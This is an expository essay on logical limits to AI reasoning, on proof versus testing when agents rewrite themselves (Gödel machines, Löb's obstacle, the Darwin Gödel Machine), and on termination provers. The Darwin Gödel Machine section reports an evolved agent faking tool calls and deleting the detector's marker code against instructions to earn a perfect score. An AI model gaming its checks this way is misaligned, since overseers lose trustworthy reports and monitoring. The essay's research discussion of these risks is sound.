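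Taken literally, the remark is too strong. A machine that says "I don't know" to everything never errs, and neither does one that answers only when it has found a proof from sound axioms. The halting theorem rules out only an infallible machine that always gives a definite answer. It leaves open whether a machine that never errs must abstain on questions that people can answer.

### Lucas, Penrose and consistency

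The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1959 that people can always answer some question that defeats a given machine. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989. In its simplest form it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine produces exactly the arithmetical statements that some mathematician can establish.
2. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows how to construct a statement G that amounts to "this machine never produces G". If the machine is consistent, meaning that it never produces both a statement and its negation, then it never produces G, so G is true.
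3. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
4. She has therefore established something that the machine can't produce, so the machine does not match her after all. The same goes for any other machine.

The third step has a gap. The reasoning shows only that G is true if the machine is consistent, and a machine that can do basic arithmetic can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the machine is consistent. Since the machine is supposed to match her reasoning, she would have to know that her reasoning is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent machine of this kind can prove its own consistency, and nobody has shown that people can establish theirs.

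In *Incompleteness ex machina*, Aaronson (2018) answered a reader who doubted that computers could match human thought. He wrote that mathematicians are not absolutely certain that their formal systems are consistent, any more than machines would be. He put his own confidence that $e + \pi$ is irrational at 99.99999%, then lowered it to 99.99% when another reader questioned the figure.

Penrose offered a more elaborate version in 1994. He assumed that mathematicians know their reasoning is sound, and derived a contradiction from the idea that they are machines. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the assumption leads to a contradiction by itself. Most logicians reject both versions.

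In 1962, C. H. Whiteley raised an objection that needs no mathematics, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can assert it and be right. He is the exception only because the sentence is about him, so this doesn't make him less intelligent than his readers.

In *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, Charlesworth (2014) explains a theorem that does not assume agents are infallible. If an agent can prove certain facts about how correctly a piece of software settles halting questions, the agent can also prove that the software lacks the agent's own ability, because there is a halting question that the agent settles by proof and the software does not settle correctly. The agent may make mistakes elsewhere. It may be a person or a program, so the theorem gives people no special advantage. The theorem also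 implies that an agent cannot prove these facts about itself.

### Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a related result about AI systems that may abstain. They use three definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if it is sound, so that every answer it gives is right. If it makes random choices, every answer it has any chance of giving must be right.
- People *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on proofs, on tests or on both, and it may be mistaken.
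- A system is *human-level* if it has some chance of solving every instance of a task for which a person has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. In the simplest case, a system A always finishes and makes no random choices. A program g, like the one in the halting proof, runs A on the question of whether g halts. It then loops forever if A outputs "yes" and stops otherwise.

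As in that proof, both "yes" and "no" would be false, so an accurate A has to abstain, and g then stops. This proves that g halts, provided that A is accurate. A person who trusts A assumes that it is, so she can prove that g halts, while A can only answer "I don't know". By the third definition, A is not human-level.

In this simple case, trusting A only saves work. Anyone can run g and watch A abstain and g stop. The record of that run proves that g halts, and the proof requires no assumption about A. A second system with more time than A could do the same.

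Running the program cannot replace trust in the full proof, which also covers systems that make random choices or may never finish. The program in that proof takes two inputs, the text of a program P and a record that is supposed to show A examining P. It checks the record step by step, which takes finite time. If the record is genuine and ends with the answer that P always halts, the program runs P on the same two inputs and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise it returns 0.

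If A is accurate, this program always halts, because it runs P only when A has answered that P always halts. But A can never give that answer about the program itself. If A had any chance of doing so, we could give the program its own text and the record of a run in which A gives that answer. The program would then have to return something different from its own output, so it would never finish, and A's answer would be false. Nobody could confirm that the program always halts by running it, because there are infinitely many possible records to try, so the person's proof depends on trusting that A is accurate.

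A also fails at other tasks when given similar programs. One program stops only if A answers that the program never stops. When this is treated as a planning problem, no plan reaches the goal. Anyone who trusts A can prove this, but A must abstain. Another program does nothing harmful unless A certifies it as harmless, in which case it enters a state that its designers have defined as harmful. An accurate safety checker must therefore withhold approval from at least one program that its users can prove harmless. This result assumes that the checker always finishes and enters no harmful states itself.

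### A short proof and a long search

The difficulty remains even when every question has a time limit, which makes them all decidable. For any number $T$, Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program that asks A whether the program itself will run for more than $T$ steps. If A says yes, the program stops. Otherwise it loops forever.

If A is accurate, the program cannot halt within $T$ steps, because it halts only after A answers that it won't halt in that time, and that answer must be true. This proof takes the same few lines whatever $T$ is. But if A gives the correct answer after $T'$ steps, the program halts after $T' + c$ steps, where $c$ is the small fixed number of steps it needs besides consulting A. The answer is true only if $T' + c$ is greater than $T$, so A must either work for nearly $T$ steps before answering or abstain.

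With $T = 10^{15}$, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would need more than eleven days, while a person who trusts A can reach the answer in a minute. Giving A the short proof wouldn't help, because the program would stop as soon as A accepted the proof and answered, making the answer false. A can always get the answer right by running the program for all $T$ steps, and the theorem shows that A can't reliably answer much faster on this program.

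The same holds for finding a route through a finite network of about $T$ points, where a short program lists the neighbours of each point. Halting questions translate into such networks as they do into planning problems. An accurate system needs nearly $T$ steps to establish that no route exists. In another version, a route exists and people can prove it, but a system with a fixed time limit never reports it.

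### Allowing for some error

A system that is allowed to be wrong occasionally might seem to escape all this. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore replace accuracy with a form of calibration. Suppose that a system, given a program, answers "halts" with some probability $p$ above zero. Their definition requires that

$$p - 0.25 \;\le\; P(\text{the program halts}) \;\le\; p + 0.25 .$$

The same condition applies to the answer "does not halt", and no condition applies to a system that always abstains. The probability in the middle comes from coin tosses made by the program being examined. If the program makes none, it halts with probability 0 or 1. In that case, a system that ever answers "halts" about a program that does halt must give this answer in at least 75% of runs.

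They prove that if a calibrated system always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system abstains. The program consults the system about itself many times, in order to find out whether $p$ is above one half. It compares the system's answers with the tosses of a fair coin, using a statistical procedure that picks the larger of two unequal probabilities correctly at least 99% of the time. If $p$ seems to be above one half, the program loops forever, and if $p$ seems to be below one half, it stops. The possible cases are:

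| How often the system answers "halts" | How often the program halts | What calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the time | At most 1% | More than 25% |
| Exactly half the time | At most 10% | At least 25% |
| Less than half the time, but sometimes | At least 99% | Less than 75% |
| Never | At least 99% | Nothing |

In the second row, the procedure usually never finishes because the two probabilities are equal. Only the last row is consistent with calibration, so the system never answers "halts" about a program that will almost certainly halt.

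The theorem states that the system always abstains on this program, but the proof establishes slightly less. The condition on "does not halt" would still let the system give that wrong answer in up to 26% of runs, though this hardly helps the system. The exact tolerance doesn't matter much either, since the same proof works for any tolerance below 0.4, and for any below 0.5 if the statistical procedure is made more reliable. At 0.5 the requirement is trivial, because a system could meet it by tossing a fair coin for every program.

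The requirement is also strict because it applies to each program separately. Calibration usually concerns many claims taken together, and a reasoner can achieve that. For example, a logical inductor sets prices of about 50 cents for programs that contradict it. Each of these prices violates Panigrahy and Sharan's condition, since each program either halts or doesn't, but together the prices are well calibrated if about half of the programs halt. Their theorem therefore doesn't rule out an agent that reports honest degrees of belief without promising to be nearly right about each program.

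### The same question in different words

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, reach a similar conclusion from questions that look much easier. People usually give the same answer to "What is the time?" and "Tell me the time!", and an AI that reasons consistently should also answer correctly however someone phrases a question. The paradox is that an AI can solve some collections of problems perfectly if each problem comes in one fixed wording, but not if it has to accept every wording.

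One example is a patient who needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments in the shortest possible time. If one treatment delivers the dose faster, she should use only that one. If the rates are equal, any split between them is correct. The rates may be written as ordinary fractions, or as programs that print closer and closer approximations.

In a simplified version, the second rate is always 1/2 and only the first varies. If each problem has only one wording, an AI can store the wording in which both rates are 1/2 and answer that problem from memory. For every other problem, it compares closer and closer approximations until they show that the rates differ, so it is never wrong.

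An AI that always answers and accepts every wording will sometimes be wrong. To see why, we can describe the first rate by a program that runs the AI on the very question in which the program appears:

1. While the AI is still working, the program prints 1/2 as its approximation.
2. If the AI recommends using the first treatment at all, the program's later approximations settle slightly below 1/2, so the patient should have used only the second.
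3. If the AI recommends only the second treatment, they settle slightly above 1/2, so she should have used only the first.

The change is small enough to be consistent with the approximations already printed. Bastounis and colleagues likewise use the AI's own code to write questions that it gets wrong. In the programming language MATLAB, such a question needs at most about 3,300 more characters than the AI's code. There are infinitely many of these errors, and more memory or computing time does not remove them.

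They stress that their proof does not come from the halting problem, and that the problems they use are strictly easier than halting. In the simplified example, an AI fails because it has to commit to an answer before it can rule out a tiny difference between the rates. It does not need to recognise every description of 1/2 to answer correctly, since any answer is right when the rates are equal.

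The mistake may matter very little. If the AI worked for a million steps before answering, the two rates might differ by only $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and the wrong treatment would then take longer by an amount no clock could measure. An agent that only needs a treatment time within a billionth of a second of the shortest can always answer, by approximating both rates closely enough and choosing whichever looks faster. The paradox arises in this example only because Bastounis and colleagues count an answer as wrong when it names the wrong durations, even if the total time is almost the shortest possible.

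### A checker that tosses coins

Bastounis and colleagues prove that checking the AI's answers with a second program is strictly harder than solving the problems. They also prove that giving the checker a correct solution to compare with is not enough. Some problems have many correct solutions, so an answer that differs from the known one may still be right.

Letting a checker toss coins does not help either, much as de Leeuw and colleagues had found for programs in general. If a randomised checker is right more than half the time on every question in some collection, an ordinary program can replace it, and in MATLAB that program is at most about 1,800 characters longer. Since no ordinary program can check every answer, no randomised checker can be right more than half the time on every question.

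Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a human-level AI cannot be "almost sure", and that it either knows its answer is correct or does no better than a coin toss. This is true if "95% sure" means that the checker is right in 95% of its runs on every possible question. The result doesn't rule out an AI that is right about 95% of the questions people actually ask it, or one that has a well-founded degree of belief of 0.95.

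### The case for "I don't know"

An AI that has to be right whenever it answers must therefore be able to abstain. Bastounis and colleagues show how it can abstain and still be useful. Their AI receives a question and a time limit. If it finds an answer and a proof in time, it gives both, and otherwise it says "I don't know". In the example of the two treatments, it compares closer and closer approximations of the rates. If the rates differ, it answers when the time limit is long enough, but if they are equal, it always abstains, even though any answer would have been correct.

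The time limit is essential because no program can determine in advance which of these questions the AI would eventually answer. That problem is semidecidable but not decidable, so the AI can only try, and give up when its time runs out. Answering "I don't know" at that point avoids the risk of wrongly answering "never halts", since it asserts nothing about what a longer search would have found. With more time, the AI can prove answers to some of the questions it had left at "I don't know", without losing any answers it had already proven.

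Bastounis and colleagues prove that an AI can correctly answer some questions in these collections even though no AI can prove those answers are right. A sound AI that must justify every answer has to abstain on these questions too. An agent that only needs to be right could do better by giving an unproved answer, but its user would have no proof to check.

Bastounis and colleagues apply their result to any human-level AI. They argue that such a system would have to pass the test described by Turing (1950), in which an interrogator asks a person and a machine written questions and tries to tell which is which. The interrogator could identify a machine that gave different answers to equivalent questions. The machine also could not refuse long questions, because a person can give the last digit of 000…01, however long the string, by scrolling to the end.

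This argument shows that people can answer some questions of any length. It doesn't show that they could answer a question containing the complete arithmetic code of an AI, and most people would say they didn't know. An AI that imitated them would also abstain. The paradox therefore counts against an AI that always answers more than against one that behaves like a careful person. Bastounis and colleagues accept this, and describe saying "I don't know" as the human way of dealing with the paradox.

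### Is the comparison with people fair?

Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their examples are worst cases, but think the limits are worth knowing given how much money goes into building such systems. They also tentatively suggest that programs which consult a system about themselves are not far-fetched once the system serves many purposes. For example, a company might ask an AI whether a software update will finish installing, when the update calls the same AI. But an update would rarely do the opposite of what the AI predicts unless someone had designed it to.

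Designers could also build a new system, A′, which also assumes that A is accurate and so proves that g halts. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that the same construction gives a new program that defeats A′. They are right, but the example also shows that the person's advantage over A has little to do with being human. A′ has the same advantage for the same reason, since it assumes that A is accurate and g does not depend on its output.

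The same trick works on a person. Suppose a machine stops if Alice does not predict that it will, and loops forever if she does. She cannot correctly predict that it will stop, but a bystander who knows she will say nothing can. Like Whiteley's sentence about Lucas, this doesn't show that the bystander is the better reasoner. Panigrahy and Sharan say they do not claim that human reasoning, which makes plenty of mistakes, is generally superior. They say they only want to show that people can solve some problems that accurate, trusted systems cannot.

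Their definition of "human-level" makes such a separation easy to obtain, because a single failure disqualifies a system. A system that settled every famous open problem in mathematics but abstained on g would not qualify. They defend the definition with an analogy to chess, where strong programs still misjudge some positions that human experts find fairly easy. They think a system described as generally intelligent should be able to handle such positions. This is reasonable for chess, where nothing prevents a better program from learning the position, but an accurate A would make its own answer to g false by giving it.

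Under this definition, a system can stop being human-level without changing any of its answers. A system that searches for proofs from axioms that are true, but that nobody is sure of, might match every proof people can give, and so be accurate and human-level. If people then came to trust it, they could prove that the program constructed to defeat it always halts. The system would no longer match every proof people can give.

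For most purposes, "as capable as people" means doing as well as people overall, including on problems where people make mistakes. Aaronson points out that an AI could change the world without being infallible. It would only need to be as good as people or better, which the theorems of Gödel and Turing do not rule out.

Trust in A may also be misplaced, since a system can pass a million tests and still be wrong about the next program. If A is not accurate, it might answer that g halts, and g would then run forever even though everyone who trusted A had "proved" that it halts. Someone who is 99% confident that A is accurate can justifiably be at least 99% confident that g halts, but that confidence is not a proof. Lucas's argument had the same weakness, because it required the mathematician to know that the machine was consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid his mistake by stating the assumption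 openly, and they acknowledge that it may be false.

A can prove that if A is accurate, then g halts, without assuming that it is accurate. It can give its user this proof and still answer "I don't know" when g consults it. A user who trusts A can then conclude that g halts.

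## When an agent may act or change itself without proof

When an agent is 99% confident of something it cannot prove, whether it should act on that belief depends on what it would gain if right, what it would lose if wrong, and how often it will face such a choice.

### A threshold for acting

Let $p$ be the probability that a conclusion is true. Suppose that acting on it brings a gain $G$ if it is true and a loss $L$ if it is false, both compared with not acting. On average, acting brings $pG - (1-p)L$, which is positive exactly when

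$$p > \frac{L}{L+G} .$$

If the gain and the loss are equal, any probability of gain above 50% is enough. If the loss is 99 times the gain, that probability must be above 99%.

A compiler, which translates a programmer's text into machine instructions, can face a cheap case and a costly one at the same time. Suppose it tries to speed up a program by carrying out one of the program's calculations in advance and storing the result. After a million steps the calculation is still running, and the compiler is 99% confident that it will never finish. It can act on this conclusion in two ways:

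- It can skip the optimisation. If it is right, it saves computing time worth 1 unit. If it is wrong, the finished program runs slightly slower than it could have, which costs 2 units. The threshold is 2/3, so 99% is ample.
- It can delete the instructions that follow the calculation, since the program would never reach them. If it is right, the program becomes smaller, which is also worth 1 unit. If it is wrong, a payroll system may lose instructions it needs, at a cost of 10,000 units. The threshold is 99.99%, so 99% is far too low.

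On average, the first choice gains 0.97 units and the second loses about 99.

The probability also has to allow for mistakes in the argument behind it. For example, the argument that Antihydra runs forever treats it as a random walk, and a connection nobody has noticed could still make it halt. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, an agent betting that Antihydra never halts should risk no more than about 1,000 times what it could gain.

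### Searching longer first

The compiler could let the calculation run longer before deleting anything. Suppose that 99.9% of the calculations that eventually finish would do so during this longer run. If the compiler deletes the instructions only when the calculation still hasn't finished, the expected loss falls from 100 units to 0.1, while the expected gain stays at 0.99. Deletion is then worthwhile if the extra computing time is worth less than 0.89 units.

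An agent that would act anyway can use a simpler test. A further search with a chance $r$ of exposing an error, if there is one, avoids an average loss of $(1-p)rL$, so it is worth making only if it uses resources worth less than that. Usually the benefit shrinks as the search goes on. If each doubling of the search time exposes half of the remaining errors, the next doubling takes twice as much time and brings half the benefit, so the benefit per unit of time falls to a quarter. A loss a million times as large then justifies only ten more doublings, or about a thousand times as much searching.

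The agent has to know $r$, which is as hard to measure as the share of late halters in the timeout formula.

### A thousand decisions

If the agent can absorb each loss, repetition makes a good bet safer, because gains and losses average out. It is different if a single error is fatal. With independent errors of probability 0.001 per decision, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 decisions is

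$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\% .$$

An agent with a fixed error rate above zero will almost certainly make an error eventually if it keeps making decisions. For example, if each decision has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 5,000 decisions is over 99%.

The agent can avoid this by demanding more certainty each time. If it allows an error probability of 0.5% for the first decision, 0.25% for the second, and half the previous allowance for each later one, the total never exceeds 1%. The tenth decision may then have an error probability of only about one in 100,000, and the hundredth less than one in $10^{32}$. The allowances can also shrink more slowly. If decision number $n$ is allowed 1% divided by $n(n+1)$, the total is still at most 1%, but the hundredth allowance is about one in a million.

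The work needed to meet an error allowance depends on the kind of evidence. Each round of the Miller–Rabin test cuts the error bound by a factor of four, so even a small allowance takes few rounds. Trials take much more work, because an agent needs about $3/\varepsilon$ independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a failure rate is below $\varepsilon$. For an allowance of one in a million, that is about three million trials.

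The 63% figure assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that all 1,000 conclusions rest on one assumption, which has a 0.001 chance of being false and makes every conclusion false if it is. The chance of any error is then 0.1%, but if the assumption is false, all 1,000 conclusions are wrong. The average number of errors is one in both cases. An agent that cannot survive a single error is better off with the shared assumption, while one that can survive a few errors but not a thousand is better off with independent ones. The schedules of shrinking allowances work in either case, because the chance of any error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent.

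Like timeouts, probable answers are unreliable if an opponent chooses the questions and the error rates come from ordinary cases. An opponent who presents the same misleading program every time can raise the error rate from 0.1% to 100%, so the agent has to consider who asked the question and why when it estimates $p$. Guarantees that cover every input, like the error bound for composite numbers in Rabin's primality test, are safer because they hold even when an opponent chooses the input, unless he can predict the agent's random choices.

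### The Gödel machine

An agent that can rewrite its own program may make many such decisions, and one bad change can damage the part of the program that judges later changes. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of its initial program deals with the environment, for example by some ordinary learning method. Another part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, the rewards and costs, and whatever the designers know about the environment. The machine works as follows:

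1. It writes a candidate program that would change some or all of its code.
2. It looks for a proof that running the candidate now has a higher expected reward than leaving the code alone and searching on. The order of the search follows Levin's method, applied to programs that write proofs.
3. If it finds such a proof in time, it runs the candidate.

The proof must show that making the present rewrite is better than leaving the machine's code alone and waiting for any other rewrite the search might find. Schmidhuber calls such rewrites globally optimal, assuming that the axioms are consistent. But consistent axioms can still describe the environment wrongly, so consistency is not quite enough for a rewrite to be optimal.

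Some of these proofs could be short. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine doubles the speed of a subroutine that it will use for the rest of its life, and the change takes negligible time. In another, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30. It should be able to prove that setting out now is better than continuing to plan the best route.

Because the proofs concern expected reward, the machine may take risks that it has proved are worth taking. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that such an agent has to assume probabilities for its observations and for the reliability of its memory, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This seems right, since the machine's proof that $pG$ exceeds $(1-p)L$ depends on a value of $p$ that comes from its assumptions.

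The machine must also ignore every improvement that it cannot prove useful. Schmidhuber concedes that Rice's theorem would leave only trivial improvements if a proof had to cover all possible inputs, but he argues that a machine with a limited lifetime meets only a limited number of events. This makes proofs possible, but not necessarily easy to find. He adds that people cannot do much either when there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. This is doubtful, since programmers improve software every day without proving that their changes help.

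### Löb's obstacle

The most useful self-rewrites would make an agent better at reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The agent cannot check each of their decisions in advance, so it needs a general reason to trust them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that an agent cannot use the most obvious reason.

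Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor with the same axioms and the same policy. It would like to argue that the successor will act only on a proof of safety, that whatever the axioms prove is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe. But the agent can't prove from its own axioms that whatever they prove is true. According to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they already prove P. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write this as

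$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P ,$$

where $\Box$ stands for "it is provable that". The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
2. Add "P is false" as a new axiom. The enlarged set proves that the original axioms do not prove P.
3. Adding "P is false" leads to a contradiction only if the original axioms prove P. The enlarged set can prove this too, so it proves its own consistency.
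4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged set must be inconsistent, which means that the original axioms prove P.

An agent can prove "if there is a proof that this action is safe, then it is safe" only if it can already prove that the action is safe. It therefore has no general argument for trusting a successor that finds proofs it has not found itself. This is worse than the familiar problem that some safe programs cannot be proved safe, because it blocks the natural argument for trusting every successor that reasons as well as the agent does.

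An agent can often prove that a set of axioms weaker than its own is sound, so it could approve a successor that uses those axioms. That successor could approve only a still weaker agent, and each later one would be weaker again. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. It also suggests restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that reason about themselves, and proposes two that remain consistent.

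Trusting the successor without a reason does not solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that trusts its future selves in this way and puts off a task forever, because it can always do the task later.

Agents that reason with probabilities may escape the obstacle, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. An agent that expects its successor to be right 99% of the time does not claim that whatever the successor concludes is true. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches theorems for such agents. The simplest covers an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once and whose reward depends only on its outward behaviour. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could get the same reward by behaving the same way without the modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since an agent that plans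 everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. Their theorem for agents that choose one response at a time assumes that the separate choices fit together well, which is much of what trust was supposed to establish. The theorems also assume that every modification is certain to work, so they don't cover changes that might fail.

Probabilistic trust also brings back the problem of repeated decisions, since every successor in a long line adds its own chance of being untrustworthy.

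### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave up proof altogether and replaced it with tests. Their system consists of programs that write code, including their own. The first is a simple coding agent, built around a language model that stays fixed, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Each round has four steps:

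1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes this feature into a copy of its code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes into the archive and attempts further tasks, up to 200 for the most promising agents.

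The first agent solved 20% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of repair jobs in real Python projects. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included tools for editing part of a file instead of replacing it, and a procedure for making several attempts and picking the best. When the first agent wrote all the modifications, progress soon levelled off. Without the archive, each poor change made later progress harder.

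The system does not require each change to be an improvement. Performance dropped twice along the line of descent that led to the best agent on SWE-bench, so keeping only tested improvements would have ended that line early.

The gains also carried over to some conditions outside the original tests. With a newer language model, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, twice the first agent's share, but the agent that evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 percentage points on SWE-bench.

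### What the tests missed

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the language model from making up tool calls. After a long exchange, it sometimes wrote out a fake call and a fake report that all the tests had passed. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model itself had written, the model was only imitating a tool call.

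One evolved agent reduced the fault and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect score after two modifications but still had the fault. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find. The researchers had hidden the detector from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more frequent when it was not hidden.

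Selection can also exaggerate a gain without any cheating. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the highest of many noisy scores will usually be too high, because selection favours agents that were lucky. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both. With only 50 tasks, the seven-point difference could be chance, but it is in the direction expected from selection.

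They also describe quantilisation, a method that limits this kind of error. An agent picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $f$ of options from a trusted source, instead of taking the highest scorer. If the scores of options from that source are wrong by at most $c$ on average, the chosen option's score overstates its value by at most $c/f$ on average, since at worst all the errors fall within the top fraction. With an average error of 0.1 points and a choice from the top 1%, the bound is 10 points. But the agent needs a source it can trust, and it has no special reason to build the same restraint into its successor.

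### How much a statistical guarantee would cost

Later systems have mostly extended the search. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of whole families of agents, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot alter its archive or the way it picks parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A mistake in that procedure could affect every later change, so errors would no longer be independent.

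A designer could guarantee a limit on the chance of ever adopting a useless change by testing each candidate with a smaller error allowance than the last. Suppose the old and new versions attempt the same $n$ fresh tasks, and the agent adopts the new version only if it solves at least 5 percentage points more of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a change that brings no improvement on average passes with probability at most $e^{-n/800}$. If the allowances add up to 1% and each is half the one before, the first candidate needs 4,239 tasks and each later one needs about 555 more than the last. The eightieth needs about 48,000. Rejected candidates also use up part of the 1%, because each had a chance to pass by luck.

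This would take a lot of testing, but it is possible with enough tasks. The guarantee covers only average performance on tasks of the same kind. A change that helps the agent solve many more tasks but makes it delete the user's files once in a million uses would almost certainly pass. To be 95% confident that such accidents are rarer than one in a million, the agent would need to complete the three million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to include the situations that cause the accidents.

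### Proofs or tests?

The best argument for tests is that useful changes almost never come with a proof. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on how the agent's language model responds to it, which nobody has axioms to derive, and the same tool may confuse a different agent. An agent that waited for a proof would probably have gained none of the 30 points on SWE-bench, and under the threshold rule a missed gain counts as a loss.

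Those who insist on proof can reply that an agent which rewrites itself thousands of times needs an error rate so low that no practical number of trials can establish it. A powerful new version will also do things that no earlier version could, so its tests may have little in common with the situations it later faces. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a wide enough search may even find programs that behave well only until the tests are over. A proof covers every case its axioms describe, including those nobody thought to test.

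The threshold rule favours tests for the Darwin Gödel Machine because a bad change did little more than waste computing time. The agents ran in isolation and under time limits, and the archive kept the earlier versions. The same test results would not justify letting a new version control a power station. There, a designer might still be able to prove something narrower than overall benefit, for example that a rewrite cannot alter the code that monitors the agent. The agent with the perfect score could remove the markers only because it was free to change the code that wrote them.

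## How reasoning systems combine guessing with proof

Even a narrow guarantee, such as a proof that a rewrite cannot alter the monitoring code, helps only if somebody can find the proof, and no general method always finds one. Designers of reasoning systems have responded in three ways. Some build systems that answer only when they have a proof. Some let a system answer without a proof but treat every answer as open to revision. Others have one program guess and another check the guess.

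### Finding something that shrinks

Termination provers are programs that try to prove that other programs stop, usually on every input. This is harder than settling whether a program stops on a single input. Running the program can't confirm that it always stops, because there are infinitely many inputs, and in general a long run can't refute it either.

One of the most common methods is to look for a ranking function, a quantity that falls on every pass through a loop and can't fall forever. *The Automatic Synthesis of Linear Ranking Functions* (2010) describes the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on as the most natural choice of values. Consider this program:

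1. Read a whole number $x$, and set $y$ to 1.
2. As long as $x$ is greater than 0, replace $x$ by $x - y$ and then add 1 to $y$.

If $x$ starts at 10, it runs through 9, 7, 4 and 0, and the program stops. To prove that it stops for every $x$, a prover can try a template such as $f(x,y) = ax + by + c$ and look for suitable coefficients. One pass lowers $f$ by

$$f(x,y) - f(x-y,\,y+1) = ay - b .$$

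With $a = 1$ and $b = c = 0$, the quantity is $x$, and each pass lowers it by $y$. This proves that the loop terminates only if $y$ is always at least 1, since $x$ would not decrease if $y$ were 0. The prover therefore needs an invariant, a fact that holds before the loop and that every pass preserves. Here the invariant is $y \ge 1$, which holds because $y$ starts at 1 and only grows. *Efficient Ranking Function-Based Termination Analysis with Bi-Directional Feedback* (2024) notes that such a proof has two unknowns, the ranking function and the invariant, and that with nested loops the search for one loop's invariant affects the search for the other's.

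Proving that some loops stop requires tracking more than one number. Suppose a loop runs as long as $x$ and $y$ are both positive, and each pass either subtracts 1 from $y$ or subtracts 1 from $x$ and resets $y$ to an arbitrary whole number. Nobody can bound the number of passes in advance, but the pair $(x, y)$ always falls in dictionary order, where (2, 1000000) comes before (3, 1). The loop stops because $x$ can fall only finitely often, and $y$ can fall only finitely often between drops in $x$.

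Every loop that makes no arbitrary choices and stops on all inputs has a ranking function, namely the number of passes remaining. The difficulty is writing it in a form that the prover can verify. For some classes of loop, there is a complete search method. According to *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026), Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko found one for linear loops, which always finds a linear ranking function if one exists. A loop with no linear ranking function may still stop.

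Lommen and Giesl describe how the prover AProVE translates a C program into a simpler one with integer variables. One component, KoAT, then searches for a proof of termination, while another, LoAT, searches for a run that never ends. If LoAT finds such a run, AProVE traces it back to an execution of the original program.

### How often provers find an answer

Researchers compare these tools in yearly competitions. Under the rules in Termination Portal's *Termination Competition 2025* (2025), a tool has 60 seconds to answer YES, NO or MAYBE. A YES or NO needs a proof, and a tool loses ten points for a wrong answer that its developers don't fix in time.

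One category uses rewriting systems, which are sets of rules for replacing parts of an expression. *Semantic Path Orders are Generalized Weighted Path Orders* (2026) reports that, with a one-minute limit, AProVE proved that 1,036 of these systems terminate, while its closest rival, NaTT, proved it for 888. *The Annotated Dependency Pair Framework for Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Term Rewriting* (2024) gives the collection's size as 1,512, so AProVE proves termination for roughly two thirds of it. Its success rate on systems that do terminate is higher, because the collection also contains some that don't. The tools also differ in which problems they leave unanswered. Neither AProVE nor NaTT gave an answer for one new system in the 2026 contest, but a newcomer called Mint proved that it terminates.

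SV-COMP (2026), a competition for tools that verify ordinary software, had 2,146 termination tasks in C. The winner, PROTON, earned 3,368 of 3,734 possible points, ahead of UAutomizer with 2,616 and AProVE with 2,077. The organisers weight the categories, so these figures are not shares of tasks solved. The ranking depends on which programs are tested. On a separate set of 215 Linux device drivers, UAutomizer earned 201 of 257 points and PROTON earned 37.

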